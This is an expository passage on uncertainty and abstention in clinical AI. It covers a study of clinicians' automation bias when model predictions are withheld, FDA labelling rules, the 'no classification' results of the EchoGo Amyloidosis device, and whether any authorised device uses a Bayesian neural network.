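The best evidence on withholding predictions comes from *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). In an online survey based on real cases, 259 clinicians from nine US states decided whether to treat patients with acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three.

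Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with an AI model. One randomly chosen group saw all the model's predictions. The other saw only the correct ones, and the software replaced the wrong ones with the message "the model defers to you". The table gives percentages for only the decisions on which the model was wrong or withheld its prediction.

| Condition | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
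|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 31 | 40 |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50 | 41 | 55 |
| Prediction withheld | 55 | 42 | 41 |

Withholding the prediction eliminated almost all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The difference between 55% and 62% accuracy was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was.

Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on screen drew attention to the other two diagnoses. Missed treatments rose by 2 points among the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support software before and by 13 points among the rest. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience may not explain the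 difference.

The usual calculation of a referral curve assumes that clinicians handle a referred case as well as they would without any software. A developer should test this assumption by measuring clinicians' error rate after the referral message appears. A hospital could also try mixing referred scans into the ordinary reading list without a message, though Jabbour and colleagues didn't test this.

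The classifier in the study used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. It hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A real classifier would probably do worse. In Leibig and colleagues' retinal study, most of the errors were in photographs that were not referred. Clinicians using such a system would find some predictions withheld and some of the displayed ones wrong.

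Whether clinicians want a model to abstain depends partly on why it is uncertain. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) surveyed them about AI systems that prescribe drugs. When the evidence was ambiguous, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15.3% wanted the software to abstain. When the model lacked knowledge, 36.9% wanted the summary and 46.9% wanted abstention. The survey measured preferences and doesn't show which display leads to better prescriptions. An interface that followed these preferences would also have to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty for each patient, which current estimates often can't do. Kampen and colleagues combine the model's uncertainty with the clinician's, which avoids the choice between abstaining and giving a full answer but requires knowing how uncertain the clinician is.

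### What the FDA asks for

A clearance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) sets out rules for one class of heart software. The maker must show that it has reduced the risk of users misreading the output. The label must explain how to interpret the result and give the device's measured performance "with appropriate confidence intervals". A non-Bayesian network can satisfy this rule, because these intervals show how precisely a study measured average performance, not the uncertainty for an individual patient.

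The FDA issued broader draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It has put the final version on its "B-list" of documents it intends to publish as resources permit.

The same clearance document reports results for EchoGo Amyloidosis 1.0, a device that can withhold its answer. It checks ultrasound videos of patients aged 65 and over with heart failure for cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. If its uncertainty is above a preset threshold, it reports "no classification", as it did for 163 of the 1,164 test patients (14.0%). The table shows how much the reported performance, in percent, depends on these patients.

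| Handling of the 163 uncertain results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 84.5 | 89.7 |
| Classified anyway | 86.4 | 76.4 |
| Counted as errors | 72.8 | 76.0 |

(The patient counts in the document give 74.7% instead of 72.8% for the last sensitivity.)

At these rates, the device would have called almost all patients with uncertain results positive, including about 48 with the disease and 112 without it. Withholding these results therefore prevents many false alarms, but about one in nine patients with the disease gets no answer. Clinicians could miss those patients if they take "no classification" as reassurance, as some may have done in Jabbour and colleagues' study. The rate of withheld results also varied between racial groups, from 6.7% for Asian patients to 19.1% for Black patients, so a single overall rate can obscure these differences.

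### Whether any authorised device is Bayesian

A device can report uncertainty without containing a Bayesian neural network. *Automated Echocardiographic Detection of Heart Failure With Preserved Ejection Fraction* (Akerman, Porumb and colleagues, 2023) describes how uncertainty is calculated in an earlier heart-failure model from Ultromics, which makes the EchoGo devices. The software cuts each video into overlapping segments of 30 frames, classifies each segment and averages the entropies of the predictions. If the average is above 0.59, it labels the result nondiagnostic, which happened for 7.3% of test patients. The predictions come from different parts of the video rather than from different weight samples.

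A device's name can mislead too. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, which the agency cleared on April 30, 2026. "Bayesian Health" is the company's name and doesn't show what kind of model the device uses.

None of these documents identifies an authorised device that uses a Bayesian neural network. That is weak evidence that none exists, because public records often leave out technical detail. A manufacturer could be using dropout or an ensemble without any public document mentioning it. Researchers reviewed the public evidence for 903 AI devices on the FDA's list partly because the available data had known shortcomings, according to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists.
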